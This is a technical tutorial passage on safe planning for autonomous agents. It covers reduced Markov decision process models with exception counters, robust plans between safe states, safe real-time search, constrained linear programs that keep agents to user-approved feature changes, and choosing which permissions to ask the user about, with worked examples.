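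In the small pavement problem, suppose that a slide is an exception and $k = 1$. The model allows no second slide, so the remaining cost from the street is 20 + 2 = 22. At the lamp-post, before any slide, low speed costs 2 + 0.02 × 22 = 2.44 and high speed costs 1 + 0.1 × 22 = 3.20, so the planner chooses low speed there. It also chooses low speed at the corner. Its predicted total cost is 4.83, close to the true value of 4.95, and its plan includes an action for the street.

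The counter creates $k+1$ copies of every state. In this problem the planner can reach seven combinations of state and counter, compared with four states in the full model, so the reduction slightly increases the planner's work. The reduction saves time in large problems, where the agent could reach most states only after several exceptions.

### Computing the next plan while acting

The agent needs a new plan before it meets more exceptions than the current one covers. Pineda and Zilberstein start the computation when the counter reaches zero, because the agent still has an action ready at that point:

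1. Solve the reduced model from the start state with the counter at $k$.
2. Carry out the plan and subtract one from the counter at each exception.
3. When the counter is at zero, look up the next action and list every state it could lead to in the full model, exceptions included.
4. Create a dummy start state with a single free action, which leads to the listed states with their true probabilities and sets the counter back to $k$.
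5. Solve the reduced model from the dummy state while the agent carries out the action from step 3.
6. When the action ends, switch to the new plan and continue from step 2.

The dummy state is necessary because planning has to start before the outcome of the agent's action is known. The planner solves from the dummy state so that it has a plan for every state the agent might end up in.

On the pavement, a robot that slides has its counter at zero and an action ready. It heads for the ramp at once and computes its next plan on the way. The new plan also allows for one slide, so the robot goes slowly again from the corner. Its average cost is 4.95, the same as under the best policy, and it never stands in the street while the planner runs.

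An implementation should start the counter at $k$, as the text of the 2019 paper does. The paper's pseudocode starts it at 0, probably because Pineda and Zilberstein counted exceptions up from zero in the 2014 version.

If every computation finishes within one action, the agent never has to stop once it has set off, even in a state that nobody labeled as unsafe. If planning takes longer, the new plan starts late and the agent has to wait. The wait is likely to come at a bad time, because the counter usually reaches zero when something has just gone wrong. For example, a robot that skidded from the near lane into the far one would stand there until its plan was ready.

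Another weakness of the algorithm is that, while replanning, the agent carries out an action from the part of the old plan that assumes no further exceptions. Suppose the robot could leave the street by climbing the kerb at a cost of 5, with a 10% chance of tipping over for good. With the counter at zero, the model leaves out tipping over, so the robot climbs the kerb instead of driving to the ramp. With $k = 2$, the planner would still account for tipping over after one slide, but not after a second.

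Some planners are too slow to produce a new plan during the trip. The original plan then has to last the whole trip, and the designer can choose $k$ based on how many surprises are likely. For the longer walk in the previous section, with ten fast moves or twenty slow ones, the chance of more than $k$ slides is as follows.

| Exceptions the plan covers ($k$) | Ten fast moves | Twenty slow moves |
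|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 33% |
| 1 | 26% | 6% |
| 2 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 0.06% |

To keep the chance below 1%, the designer would need $k = 4$ at high speed but only $k = 2$ at low speed.

Pineda and Zilberstein also give an anytime version, in which the agent can interrupt the planner at any moment and still get an action. It plans during every action instead of waiting for the counter to reach zero. When the agent needs its next action, the planner picks the one with the lowest estimated cost, always allowing the full $k$ exceptions. This removes the problem with the kerb if the planner has had time to account for tipping over. If the agent interrupts it too early, the estimates may be poor, and a badly chosen action in traffic could be worse than standing still.

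Two of their suggestions for future work would give the planner more time. It could start making a new plan at the first exception, while the old plan still has some allowance left, or it could prepare for the most likely exceptions before any happen.

### What the allowance costs and gains

Pineda and Zilberstein tested the method on a racetrack with 34,897 states and three alternative goals. The car's attempts to change speed sometimes failed or went wrong. The table compares the results of planning with one main outcome per action to those of solving the full model.

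| Exceptions ($k$) | Increase in expected cost | Planning time, as a share of the full model's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19–35% | about 0.01% |
| 1 | 2.4–3.7% | 0.3–1.8% |
| 2 | 1.0–1.5% | 6–25% |
| 3 | 0.4–0.8% | 48–119% |

Allowing for one exception removes most of the extra cost and takes under 2% of the time needed to plan with the full model. A third exception gains less than one percentage point, and for one goal it makes planning slower than with the full model. Adding a second main outcome with $k = 0$ helps less, and for one goal it slightly raises the cost.

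These costs leave out the time the car would spend waiting for a plan, which the 2014 experiments on a similar track included. Each move took one second, and the planners with $k = 0$ had no action ready after an exception. Pineda and Zilberstein therefore computed a quick plan to bring the car to a halt and added its cost to the total. With one main outcome, the totals for the three goals were 18.8, 18.8 and 26.1 when $k = 0$, and 14.6, 13.8 and 18.9 when $k = 1$. The totals for $k = 1$ were within 4% of the cost of the best possible driving if planning took no time. The experiment counts a stop only as lost time, although a car that halts on a racetrack may also be hit.

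In tests of the anytime version, the planner had between 0.05 and 6.4 seconds per move. When it used a model with one main outcome and one exception, it did better than every alternative at time limits of 0.2 seconds or less. With the full model, it needed at least 3.2 seconds to do about as well.

### Choosing the main outcomes

The choice of main outcomes can matter as much as the number of exceptions. On three other racetracks, Pineda and Zilberstein compared the best determinization with the best reduction that kept two main outcomes, both with $k = 0$. The table shows how far the cost of each exceeded the lowest possible cost.

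| Track | States | Best determinization | Best two-outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 239 | 9.22% | 5.40% |
| Medium | 2,219 | 28.18% | 7.42% |
| Large | 24,587 | 48.91% | 11.53% |

The all-outcomes determinization more than doubled the cost on every track. It may produce a plan in which the car does nothing and that relies on an unlikely change of speed to push the car the right way.

Pineda and Zilberstein found in 2014 that planners should not keep the most likely outcome in Triangle Tireworld, the triangular road map with flat tyres. They later repeated the test with 50 trials per problem. With the flat tyre as the main outcome, the car succeeded in all 50 trials on nine problems and in 28 on the tenth, where the planner ran out of time. With the intact tyre, it succeeded in 30, 10 and 4 trials on the first three problems and in none from the fourth onwards. A planner that assumes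 a flat tyre after every move keeps to roads where spares are available.

The 2019 paper gives 60% as the chance of a flat tyre in one place and as the chance of no flat tyre in another. The chance of a flat was almost certainly 40%, since the problem file printed in the 2014 paper sets it at 0.4 and both papers say the tyre is more likely to stay intact. The 2008 planning competition version uses 50%.

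Always assuming the worst isn't a good general rule either, and Pineda and Zilberstein report that it does badly on the racetrack. They instead choose the main outcomes by experiment on a small problem of the same kind. One of their methods starts with the full model and repeatedly removes the outcome whose removal raises the cost least. Building the model up would be less reliable, because adding one outcome may not change the plan until another is added too. Suppose route A really costs 20 on average and route B costs 51, but the model keeps only A's bad outcome (101) and B's good one (6). Adding A's good outcome lowers its predicted cost to 20, but the planner still chooses B at 6. It switches to A only after B's bad outcome is added too.

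When mishaps are permanent, a good choice of main outcomes may not be enough. Pineda and Zilberstein ran 50 rounds of each of ten 2008 competition problems in which blocks can detonate. With the best determinization and no exceptions allowed, their planner had any success on only three of the ten problems. It completed 214 of the 500 rounds with one exception allowed, and 252 with three.

RFF, a planner that Teichteil-Königsbuch, Kuter and Infantes published in 2010, limits the probability of a surprise instead of the number of surprises. As Pineda and Zilberstein describe it, RFF starts with a deterministic plan and looks for states that the agent might reach but the plan does not cover. It computes actions for these states with a method like FF-Replan's, adding them to an "envelope" of covered states. RFF stops planning when the probability of leaving the envelope falls below a threshold,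 which Pineda and Zilberstein set at 0.2 in their tests. On the walk with ten fast moves, RFF could stop once it had prepared for a slide on eight of them, because the chance of a slide on the other two is only 0.19. The two unprepared moves might be the ones beside the busiest stretch of road. A designer whose states are labelled safe or unsafe could instead count only the probability of leaving the envelope for an unsafe state, and set a much lower threshold for it.

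### Plans that outside events cannot upset

Chrpa and colleagues study dangers from the environment. In their model, the agent's actions always work as intended, but after each action any of several events may occur, such as a ship moving or a platform shrinking. If ten independent events are possible, one turn can end in up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so preparing a response to every combination soon becomes impractical.

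They look instead for a robust plan, which is a fixed sequence of actions that reaches its goal whatever events occur. To check a plan $a_1, \dots, a_n$, they keep two sets of facts at each step $i$. The set $p_+^i$ contains facts that events might have made true by then, and $p_-^i$ contains facts that events might have made false. Both sets are empty at the start and grow as follows:

$$p_+^i = \big(p_+^{i-1} \setminus \text{del}(a_i)\big) \cup \bigcup_{e \in E_i} \text{add}(e)$$

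$$p_-^i = \big(p_-^{i-1} \setminus \text{add}(a_i)\big) \cup \bigcup_{e \in E_i} \text{del}(e)$$

Here add is the set of facts that an action or event makes true, and del is the set it makes false. $E_i$ is the set of events that could occur at step $i$ if every fact in $p_+^{i-1}$ were true in addition to the facts the plan predicts. The plan is robust if no action needs a fact that an earlier event might have made false, and no event could have undone any part of the goal by the end.

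The check assumes that events can do as much as possible and the agent as little as possible. It follows one sequence of steps instead of the 1,024 branches. It never accepts a plan that events could disrupt, but it can reject a good plan because it may combine events that could not all happen in the same run.

Chrpa and colleagues call the problem with shrinking platforms Perestroika, after a video game. In this problem, the check works as follows for an agent that sets off across a row of large platforms.

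| After move | Agent stands on | What may have happened to that platform | Can the agent count on its next move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First platform | Shrunk to medium | Yes |
| 2 | Second platform | Shrunk to small | Yes |
| 3 | Third platform | Disappeared | No |

A robust plan can therefore cross two shrinking platforms to reach a solid one, but not three. The uncertainty grows with every step, so robust plans tend to be short.

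An ordinary deterministic planner can find these plans if the designer rewrites the problem. After each real action, Chrpa and colleagues add an artificial one that applies the harmful effects of every event that might have occurred. They also keep two copies of any fact that matters to both the agent and the events, one to record whether the agent can still rely on it and the other to record whether an event could still use it.

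### From one safe state to the next

Few tasks are short enough for a single robust plan, so Chrpa and colleagues link several robust plans through safe states, which events alone cannot turn into dead ends. To keep the safe states close together along the route, the planner allows at most $d$ consecutive actions that might end in an unsafe state. A counter starts at $d$, drops by one with each such action, and resets to $d$ after an action that always ends in a safe state.

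The agent starts in a safe state and proceeds as follows:

1. Look for a robust plan all the way to the goal, and carry it out if there is one.
2. Otherwise, plan a route that ignores events, with $d = 1$. If no such route exists, raise $d$ by one and try again, up to a chosen limit.
3. Find the longest opening part of the route that events cannot upset and that is sure to end in a safe state. Carry out that part.
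4. If there is no such part, look for a robust detour to the next safe state on the route.
5. If there is no detour either, wait for one turn, look at the surroundings again and return to step 3.

In one example, an underwater vehicle has to cross the paths that a ship may take. At the first crossing, the ship would need eight steps to get in the way and the vehicle needs five to get clear, so the vehicle goes ahead. At the next crossing, the ship has enough time to interfere, so the vehicle stops in a safe cell, observes where the ship is and passes behind it.

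Chrpa and colleagues ran four methods 100 times on each of six underwater problems and six Perestroika problems. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates on each set.

| Method | Underwater vehicle | Perestroika |
|---|---|---|
| Replan when the next action is impossible | 49–98% | 1–24% |
| Replan after every event | 47–93% | 0–15% |
| Retreat to a safe state when a dead end is near | 80–100% | 83–100% |
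| Robust plans between safe states | 100% | 100% |

Replanning after every event did worse on all the Perestroika problems than replanning only when necessary. Up-to-date plans did not help much, because each still ignored what the platforms might do next. In this model, the agent and its surroundings take turns, and planning does not use up a turn, so the failures come from the plans themselves. Replanning in unsafe places would probably do even worse if the world kept changing while the agent planned.

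On the first Perestroika problem, the safe-state method also took fewer actions than the method that retreats, averaging 29 compared with 61. It spent at most 7 seconds planning per problem, while replanning after every event took up to 44. Chrpa and colleagues also tried PRP, a planner that prepares for all possible outcomes in advance. It solved one of the twelve problems, in 987 seconds, and found no plan for the others within half an hour.

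The main weakness is that the agent may wait forever even when the task is possible. For example, it could cross three shrinking platforms by stepping onto the first one and watching the other two, then going on if they stayed large enough and stepping back if they did not. The method cannot find this strategy because it is not a fixed sequence, but depends on what the agent sees along the way.

### Searching with a way back to safety

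Chrpa and colleagues assume that the agent has unlimited time to plan in a safe state. In their 2018 work on real-time search, Cserna and colleagues give the planner a fixed time for each decision while the agent keeps moving. Conventional real-time search methods examine as many states as they can in that time and then head for the most promising one, which may lie just before a dead end.

The SafeRTS algorithm divides its planning time between looking for a way to the goal and a way to safety. It first examines ten states in the direction of the goal. It then takes the most promising state found and uses the same effort to try to connect it to a safe state, guided by an estimate of the distance to safety. If it fails, it doubles the effort for the next round, and if it succeeds, it goes back to ten states. When time runs out, the agent follows a route only as far as a state from which it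 knows a way to safety. If it has found no such route, it stays where it is, provided that its present state allows that.

Cserna and colleagues tested SafeRTS on 100 maps full of moving obstacles and on three racetracks with 25 starting positions each, and SafeRTS reached the goal every time. The conventional method failed on a significant share of the problems even when it could examine 1,000 states per move. A simpler variant, which noted any safe states it came across but did not search for them, was safer than the conventional method but still unreliable.

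They prove that SafeRTS always keeps the agent safe and eventually reaches the goal if, among other conditions, the agent starts in a safe state, can stay in any safe state, and can reach the goal from all of them. They also prove that no real-time method can be safe everywhere. Suppose a road forks, with the goal at the end of one branch and a dead end on the other, and the planner can examine $k$ states before it has to choose. If both branches begin with $k+1$ states that look the same, the planner can only guess. In 2019, Cserna and colleagues published an improved framework based on the same approach.

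SafeRTS plans while the agent moves and always keeps a path back to safety, which makes it attractive for a robot near traffic. However, it assumes that each action has one outcome and that the agent knows how every obstacle will move. One unexpected car could block its only path back. A robust plan is harder to find but would still work if the car appeared, as long as the model included that possibility.

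### Finishing the planning before the agent sets off

Some recent work does the slow computation in advance. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a list of rules for a family of similar problems. A typical rule allows any move that brings the robot closer to its goal and cannot make it slip into the path of an obstacle. Before each run, a program called a probabilistic model checker calculates whether the rules meet the requirements on the new map. If they don't, the system tries other stored lists or has the language model write a new one. If that fails too, it normally postpones the run.

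The rules give an action in every state, so the robot never has to stop and replan. It waits only before it starts, when waiting is more likely to be safe. In the grid worlds that Arya and colleagues used for testing, each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise slips to one side, and an obstacle patrols the map. Rules written by Claude Haiku 5.5 for small maps passed the check on about 90% of new maps, most of them larger. A typical check took 2.7 seconds, while computing a new strategy for a map took 15 to 103 times as long. Writing a new list of rules took about 13 minutes, and the time saved by using it exceeded this after about nine maps of 10 × 10 cells or three of 14 × 14.

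The method guarantees safety only with the probability that the designer requires. In these tests, the robot had to avoid the obstacle with a probability of at least 0.7 on each of three stages, so a list could pass the check even if the robot collided on up to 30% of runs in any one stage. A designer could require a higher probability, but fewer lists would pass. The method also failed on Pac-Man games of more than 20 steps, for which no list passed.

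*When to Plan* (2026) keeps the planning on board but lets the agent avoid it where possible. The agent learns to switch between a fast reactive policy, which is correct only in situations like those in its training, and a slower planner that is correct everywhere. Planning $h$ steps ahead and then taking those steps earns a reward of

$$-\alpha h - h$$

where $\alpha$ is the time needed to plan one step. The formula charges the same for thinking in every state. For a robot near a road, the designer could let $\alpha$ depend on the state and make it very high in the street, so that the robot would learn to plan before it left the pavement.

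*PACE* (2026) has robots reason while an action is still running. It describes alternating between thinking and acting as a constraint that embodied systems have treated as fixed, though Pineda and Zilberstein had already removed it for Markov decision processes in 2014. Both approaches face the same difficulty if the reasoning takes longer than the action.

### Which method suits which danger

An allowance for exceptions works better when the danger comes from the agent's own mistakes. Chrpa and colleagues assume that actions work as intended, so a designer would have to model the robot's slide as an event that may follow any move. No plan could then guarantee that the robot would reach even the lamp-post, so the planner would find no robust plan and the robot would wait at the corner forever.

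Robust plans are better suited to ships, cars and other things that move by themselves. If several ships may each move or stay at every step, a model with one main outcome treats nearly every combination as an exception, and the counter soon reaches zero. A robust plan needs no counter because it works for all the combinations, but it requires safe states that are close together. Where they are far apart, Chrpa and colleagues recommend methods based on Markov decision processes, which are meant to maximise the chance of success but don't guarantee it.

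An agent whose planner reliably finishes within the duration of one action can replan while acting and may not need labels. With a slower planner, it is safer to stop only in approved states or to check a complete set of rules beforehand. The 0/1 reduced model is another option if the unsafe states are few and well labelled.

A designer could also combine an allowance for exceptions with approved stopping places. The agent would wait in an approved state until it had a plan that covered $k$ exceptions on the way to the next one, where the count of exceptions would restart. On the walk with ten fast moves and a planner too slow to run on the way, a plan with $k = 2$ fails on 7% of trips. With one approved stop halfway, a trip fails only if more than two slides happen in the same five-move half, which lowers the failure rate to below 2%.

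## Restricting the agent to changes the user has approved

An agent that prepares for surprises may still enter any state it has an action for. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter rule that treats unknown features as locked and lets the agent enter only approved states, which differ from the starting state only in free features. They call the best policy that stays within these states safely-optimal.

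### The rule as a linear program

Let $U$ be the set of states in which at least one locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value. The agent must complete its task without entering $U$.

Value iteration has no convenient place for such a rule. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a linear program, a problem in which a solver maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, credit the approach to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs. The program is

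$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_x \quad & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \sum_{a'} x(s',a') = \gamma \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, T(s,a,s') + \delta(s',s_0) && \text{for every state } s' \\
& x(s,a) = 0 && \text{for every } s \in U \text{ and every } a \\
& x(s,a) \ge 0 && \text{for every } s \text{ and } a
\end{aligned}
$$

The variable $x(s,a)$ is an occupancy measure, the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times counting less if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The reward $r(s,a)$ is the negative of the cost in earlier examples, so the objective is the agent's expected total reward.

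The equation with $\delta$ is the flow constraint, which requires the agent to act in $s'$ as often as it arrives there. The term $\delta(s',s_0)$ adds one arrival for the starting state $s_0$. The next line sets the occupancy of every unapproved state to zero. The last line rules out negative occupancies. The paper does not write out this last constraint, but an implementation needs it.

To turn a solution into a policy, the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a) / \sum_{a'} x(s,a')$. If the sum is zero, the agent never reaches that state and needs no action for it. If the program used the full model and the model is correct, an agent that follows this policy never has to replan.

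The program has one variable for every state-action pair. An office robot with 400 states and four actions needs 1,600 variables, which is a manageable number, but describing the state with thirty yes-or-no features would require more than four billion. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that large problems can be intractable, and that approximate methods may not guarantee safety.

### Solving the room by hand

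In Zhang and colleagues' example, a robot starts in the bottom left corner of a floor plan and has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. The other routes go through door 1, which is open, and door 2, which is closed. On the way to door 2, the robot can push box 1 or box 2 aside or walk around all the boxes. The boxes may contain something fragile, and only the user knows what is in them.

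The paper ranks the routes but gives no rewards for them, so the numbers here are invented.

| Route | Reward for each step | Total | Features it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | Cross carpet −4, turn off switch −1 | −5 | Carpet |
| Box 1 | Enter −2, move box 1 −3, open door 2 −1, turn off switch −2 | −8 | Box 1, door 2 |
| Box 2 | Enter −2, move box 2 −4, open door 2 −1, turn off switch −2 | −9 | Box 2, door 2 |
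| Long way | Enter −2, walk around −7, open door 2 −1, turn off switch −2 | −12 | Door 2 |

Every action has a certain outcome. Let $\gamma = 1$ and let the run end at the switch. The robot has a choice in only two places. At the start it crosses the carpet ($x_c$) or enters through door 1 ($x_e$), and once inside it moves box 1 ($x_1$), moves box 2 ($x_2$) or takes the long way ($x_w$). The flow constraint gives

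$$x_c + x_e = 1, \qquad x_1 + x_2 + x_w = x_e$$

Each later step has the same occupancy as the choice that leads to it, so the program maximises

$$-5x_c - 8x_1 - 9x_2 - 12x_w$$

Suppose the user has approved only opening door 2. The zero-occupancy rule sets $x_c$ to 0 because crossing would dirty the carpet, and sets $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0 because the boxes must stay where they are. The flow constraint then forces $x_e = 1$ and $x_w = 1$, so the robot takes the long route.

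| Features the user has freed, besides the switch and the robot's position | Solution | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | None exists | – |
| Boxes 1 and 2 | None exists | – |
| Door 2 | Long way | −12 |
| Door 2 and box 2 | Move box 2 | −9 |
| Door 2 and box 1 | Move box 1 | −8 |
| Carpet | Cross carpet | −5 |

With no permissions, all the routes have zero occupancy and the first equation becomes 0 = 1, so the program is infeasible. Permission to move the boxes does not make it feasible because the robot still has to open door 2.

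The solver might not report a problem if the robot could also stand still and $\gamma$ were below 1, because standing still changes no feature and satisfies the flow constraint. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, therefore require the occupancy of the goal states to be at least $\delta_G$. Their experiments use $\delta_G = 0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.9.

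### Constraints, missing actions and penalties

Zhang and colleagues mention two alternatives to constraints. A designer can remove unsafe actions from the model or heavily penalize unapproved states.

Removing actions gives the same guarantee as the constraints if the designer keeps removing them until none leads to a dead end. In the room example with no changes approved, the designer first deletes crossing the carpet, moving either box and opening door 2. The robot could still walk around the boxes and get stuck at door 2, so the designer next deletes walking around them. Entering the room is now a dead end, so the designer deletes that too. The robot then has no action left at the start, which shows that no safe policy exists. If some actions remain, any ordinary planner can choose among them.

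Repeating the deletion matters more when the environment keeps changing on its own. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls a state irrecoverable if it is not a violation but leads to one whatever the agent does. A car too close to a pedestrian to brake in time is in such a state. If the designer deletes only the last action before the collision, the car can still drive into a position where every action is forbidden and a collision is certain.

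Penalties let the designer keep an ordinary planner and all the actions, but the penalty has to be large enough. Suppose in the room example, entering an unapproved state ends the run with a penalty $P$, and only door 2 is free. Crossing the carpet then yields $-P$ and the long way yields −12, so the robot stays off the carpet only if $P$ is more than 12.

Thomas and colleagues derive a sufficient penalty for deterministic problems. In their model, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and loses $C$ at every step. If rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and an irrecoverable state leads to a violation within $H$ steps, every safe action is better than every unsafe one when

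$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

The proof compares the best possible outcome of an unsafe action, a reward of $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then $-C$ forever, with the worst possible outcome of a safe one, a reward of $r_{\min}$ forever. With rewards between −1 and 0 and $\gamma = 0.9$, $C$ has to exceed 2.9 if violations follow within 10 steps, and 194 if they can take up to 50 steps.

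Thomas and colleagues extend the result to an agent that learns its model. The model predicts a set of possible next states, and the agent judges each action by the worst of them. The guarantee holds only if the true next state is always in the set and at least one action looks good enough even in the worst case. Using the worst prediction made the agent explore too little, so in their experiments they averaged the predictions instead. The guarantee therefore does not cover the agents they tested.

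When outcomes are uncertain, even a huge penalty may not keep the agent out of unsafe states. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, define a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, which may leave some risk. They propose a penalty that makes the best policy safe in this sense:

$$\bar{R} = \min\Big\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{K}\Big\}$$

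If the agent enters an unsafe state, the run ends with a reward just below $\bar{R}$. $D$ is the longest expected time that any policy takes to finish, and $K$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. The penalty grows as tasks get longer and as chance plays a larger part. Nangue Tasse and colleagues call this bound exact, but it can give a larger penalty than necessary. If the room has only the carpet route and the long way, the formula gives a penalty of $(7 - 1) \times 4 = 24$, although anything over 12 is enough. An excessive penalty also slows learning for agents that learn by trial and error.

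| Method | Guarantee, given a correct full model | If no safe policy exists |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints in the program | The agent never enters an unapproved state | The program has no solution |
| Repeated removal of unsafe actions | The agent never enters an unapproved state | No action remains at the start |
| Heavy penalty | The agent never enters one if it can finish without any risk and the penalty is large enough | The agent may go ahead anyway |

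The last column is a strong reason to prefer constraints. If the user has approved nothing in the room and the robot has to finish, every route incurs the penalty $P$, so the optimal route crosses the carpet however large $P$ is.

### When any slip is forbidden

The transitions in the room are deterministic. If outcomes are uncertain, the zero-occupancy rule forbids any action with even a one-in-a-million chance of an unapproved change.

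To apply the rule to the pavement robot, the designer first has to separate the street from the robot's position. Position is normally a free feature, and if it covers every location, the robot may drive into the street. Suppose, then, that "in the street" is a separate feature that the user has not approved. In the small pavement problem, with its corner, lamp-post and door, let $x_{cf}$ and $x_{cs}$ be the occupancies for going fast and slowly from the corner, and $x_{lf}$ and $x_{ls}$ the same for the lamp-post. The flow constraint for the street is

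$$x_{\text{street}} = 0.1\,(x_{cf} + x_{lf}) + 0.02\,(x_{cs} + x_{ls})$$

If $x_{\text{street}}$ is zero, all four occupancies on the right must be zero. But the robot starts at the corner, so $x_{cf} + x_{cs}$ must be at least 1. The program therefore has no solution, and the robot is not allowed to move at either speed.

A reduced model such as the most-likely-outcome determinization would hide this problem. It leaves out slides, so the program would return the fast plan as if it were safe. A designer who combines the program with a reduced model therefore has to keep every outcome that changes an unapproved feature.

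In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing zero with an upper bound when transitions are uncertain:

$$\sum_{s \in U} \sum_a x(s,a) \le \varepsilon$$

With $\gamma = 1$, a robot that goes slowly on both stretches enters the street an average of 0.041 times per trip, and one that goes fast on both enters it 0.235 times. The program therefore has a solution only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.041. The street now has positive occupancy, so the solution also includes an action for it, and the robot does not need to replan there.

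A looser bound can make the robot act at random. In the longer walk from earlier, where getting back after a slide costs 5, covering all ten stretches at high speed has a total cost of 15 and one expected slide, while low speed has a total cost of 22 and 0.4 expected slides. If $\varepsilon = 0.55$, the lowest-cost solution is equivalent to going fast on two stretches, slowly on seven, and choosing the speed for the last by a coin toss, for an expected cost of 20.25. A user might reasonably object to a robot that chooses its speed at random beside a road, and the designer can rule this out only by solving a harder problem.

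The bound also removes the guarantee about any single run. A robot with $\varepsilon = 0.041$ will still enter the street about 41 times in a thousand trips.

Discounting can weaken the bound much further. If $\gamma = 0.9$, a visit at step 30 counts as only $0.9^{30}$, or about 0.042. A bound of 0.05 would then allow a plan that is certain to put the robot in the street for that one step. The zero rule avoids this because discounting never turns a positive number into zero.

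Occupancy also measures time in unapproved states, which may not match the harm. A vase that breaks ten steps before the end of a run counts ten times as much as one that breaks on the last step, so the agent could satisfy the bound by breaking it later. To limit the number of times the agent crosses from approved to unapproved states, a designer can instead use

$$\sum_{s \notin U} \sum_a \sum_{s' \in U} x(s,a)\,T(s,a,s') \le \varepsilon$$

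This is still a linear constraint, and with $\gamma = 1$ it also keeps the probability of ever entering $U$ at or below $\varepsilon$.

### Objections to permission lists

A list of permitted changes can cover only features the agent represents. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that constrained methods rely heavily on the agent's description of the world, which may include only what matters for its task. If the agent's model of the room has no feature for whether the carpet is clean, the program returns the carpet route as safe. Treating unknown features as locked does not help, because the agent has to represent a feature before it can treat it as unknown.

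TurnTrout's *Worrying about the Vase* describes a related problem with whitelists, a softer kind of permission list. The agent divides the world into objects, estimates what each object is, and is penalized when its actions change those estimates in ways not on the list. An agent that represents a tiled floor as one object is penalized for breaking it up. If it later represents the floor as many separate tiles, it may remove them without penalty. The whitelist also misses changes to information, such as the loss of someone's files when the agent passes a magnet over a hard drive.

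One reply is that harm not covered by the list often causes changes that are covered. Pollution, for example, eventually affects objects the agent recognises. The designer can also add features, although this makes the linear program larger. Doing so is probably worthwhile for the things people care about most, but the designer still has to think of them.

Another objection is that the agent may interfere with changes it did not cause. The set $U$ contains every state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value, no matter who changed it. If a colleague might open a third door while the robot is crossing the room, the robot may be able to satisfy the program only by blocking that door. TurnTrout calls such agents "clingy". The agent that took a customer's sushi off the conveyor belt behaved in the same way.

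Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that features stay the same unless the robot changes them. This assumption is reasonable for an empty office at night but not for one with people in it. TurnTrout suggests giving each kind of change a quota, equal to the number of times it would have happened without the agent, and penalising only the excess. Krakovna and colleagues use an inaction baseline for the same purpose, although this can give the agent a reason to undo its own good work.

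With the linear program, a designer could forbid actions that change a locked feature instead of forbidding states where it has changed. The model would have to separate the agent's actions from outside events, as Chrpa et al.'s model does. The colleague could then open the third door without making the robot's plan unacceptable. But the robot could also ring a bell to get someone to open door 2, and whether that respects the user's wishes depends on who answers and why the door was closed.

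The most common objection is that permission lists are too restrictive. Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty instead of constraints for this reason. TurnTrout accepts that a list will be incomplete but argues that this leads to "missed opportunities, but not unsafe behavior". In tests on 100 random grid worlds, the agent with a permission list completed every level without a side effect at reasonable levels of sensor noise, while an ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases.

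That reply is convincing for a robot in a quiet room, where the worst result is that the switch stays on. It is weaker for a robot in traffic, because refusing to move can cause an accident. A designer should therefore check that the agent has somewhere safe to wait before relying on a strict list.

For software agents, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) proposes asking for less permission in advance. The agent runs a command, the file system shows it which files changed, and the agent undoes its mistakes. The user reviews the remaining changes together at the end, which reduces approval requests and the fatigue they cause. The system still controls access to secrets beforehand, because the agent cannot undo reading a file. A robot could likewise leave reversible changes for later review and ask before making irreversible ones, but physical changes are harder to classify. For instance,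 a robot that pushes a box can move it back but cannot repair anything that broke inside.

The user can also add changes to the list when the agent asks. In the room, a robot that may open only door 2 must take the long way and gets a reward of −12. Permission to dirty the carpet would raise this to −5, while permission to move box 2 would raise it only to −9, so some questions are worth more of the user's time than others.

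## Asking the user which further changes are safe

The robot in the room does not know whether it may change any of the three boxes, the three doors or the carpet. Zhang and colleagues consider asking about all seven too tedious for the user, and some of the answers would not affect the robot's route. Their agent first works out which features could affect its plan. How it then chooses its questions depends on whether it already has a safe policy to improve or still has to find one.

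### Finding the features that matter

A feature is worth asking about only if the robot might want to change it. To find such features, Zhang and colleagues consider every combination of answers the user could give and compute the safely-optimal policy for each, using the linear program from the previous section. The results are called dominating policies:

$$\Gamma = \Big\{ \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_\Phi} V^\pi \;:\; \Phi \subseteq \Phi_? \Big\}$$

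Here $\Phi_?$ is the set of unknown features, $\Phi$ is the subset that the user turns out to have locked, $\Pi_\Phi$ is the set of policies that change no locked feature, and $V^\pi$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$. A feature is relevant if at least one dominating policy changes it.

The user could lock any of 2⁷ = 128 subsets of the seven features, which would mean solving 128 linear programs. The DomPolicies algorithm avoids most of this work by building up its list of relevant features as it goes:

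1. Solve the program with every unknown feature free, and list the features that the resulting policy changes.
2. Take the smallest subset of the list that is still unexamined, lock those features and solve the program again.
3. Add any newly changed features to the list, and repeat step 2 until no subset remains.

The algorithm skips a subset if it can infer the result. Locking only box 1, for example, makes no difference, because the robot would cross the carpet and leave the box where it is. And if no policy can finish the task with certain features locked, locking more of them will not help. With the invented rewards from the previous section, the algorithm solves five programs:

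| Features locked | Best remaining route | Reward | Features added to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Carpet | −5 | Carpet |
| Carpet | Box 1 | −8 | Box 1, door 2 |
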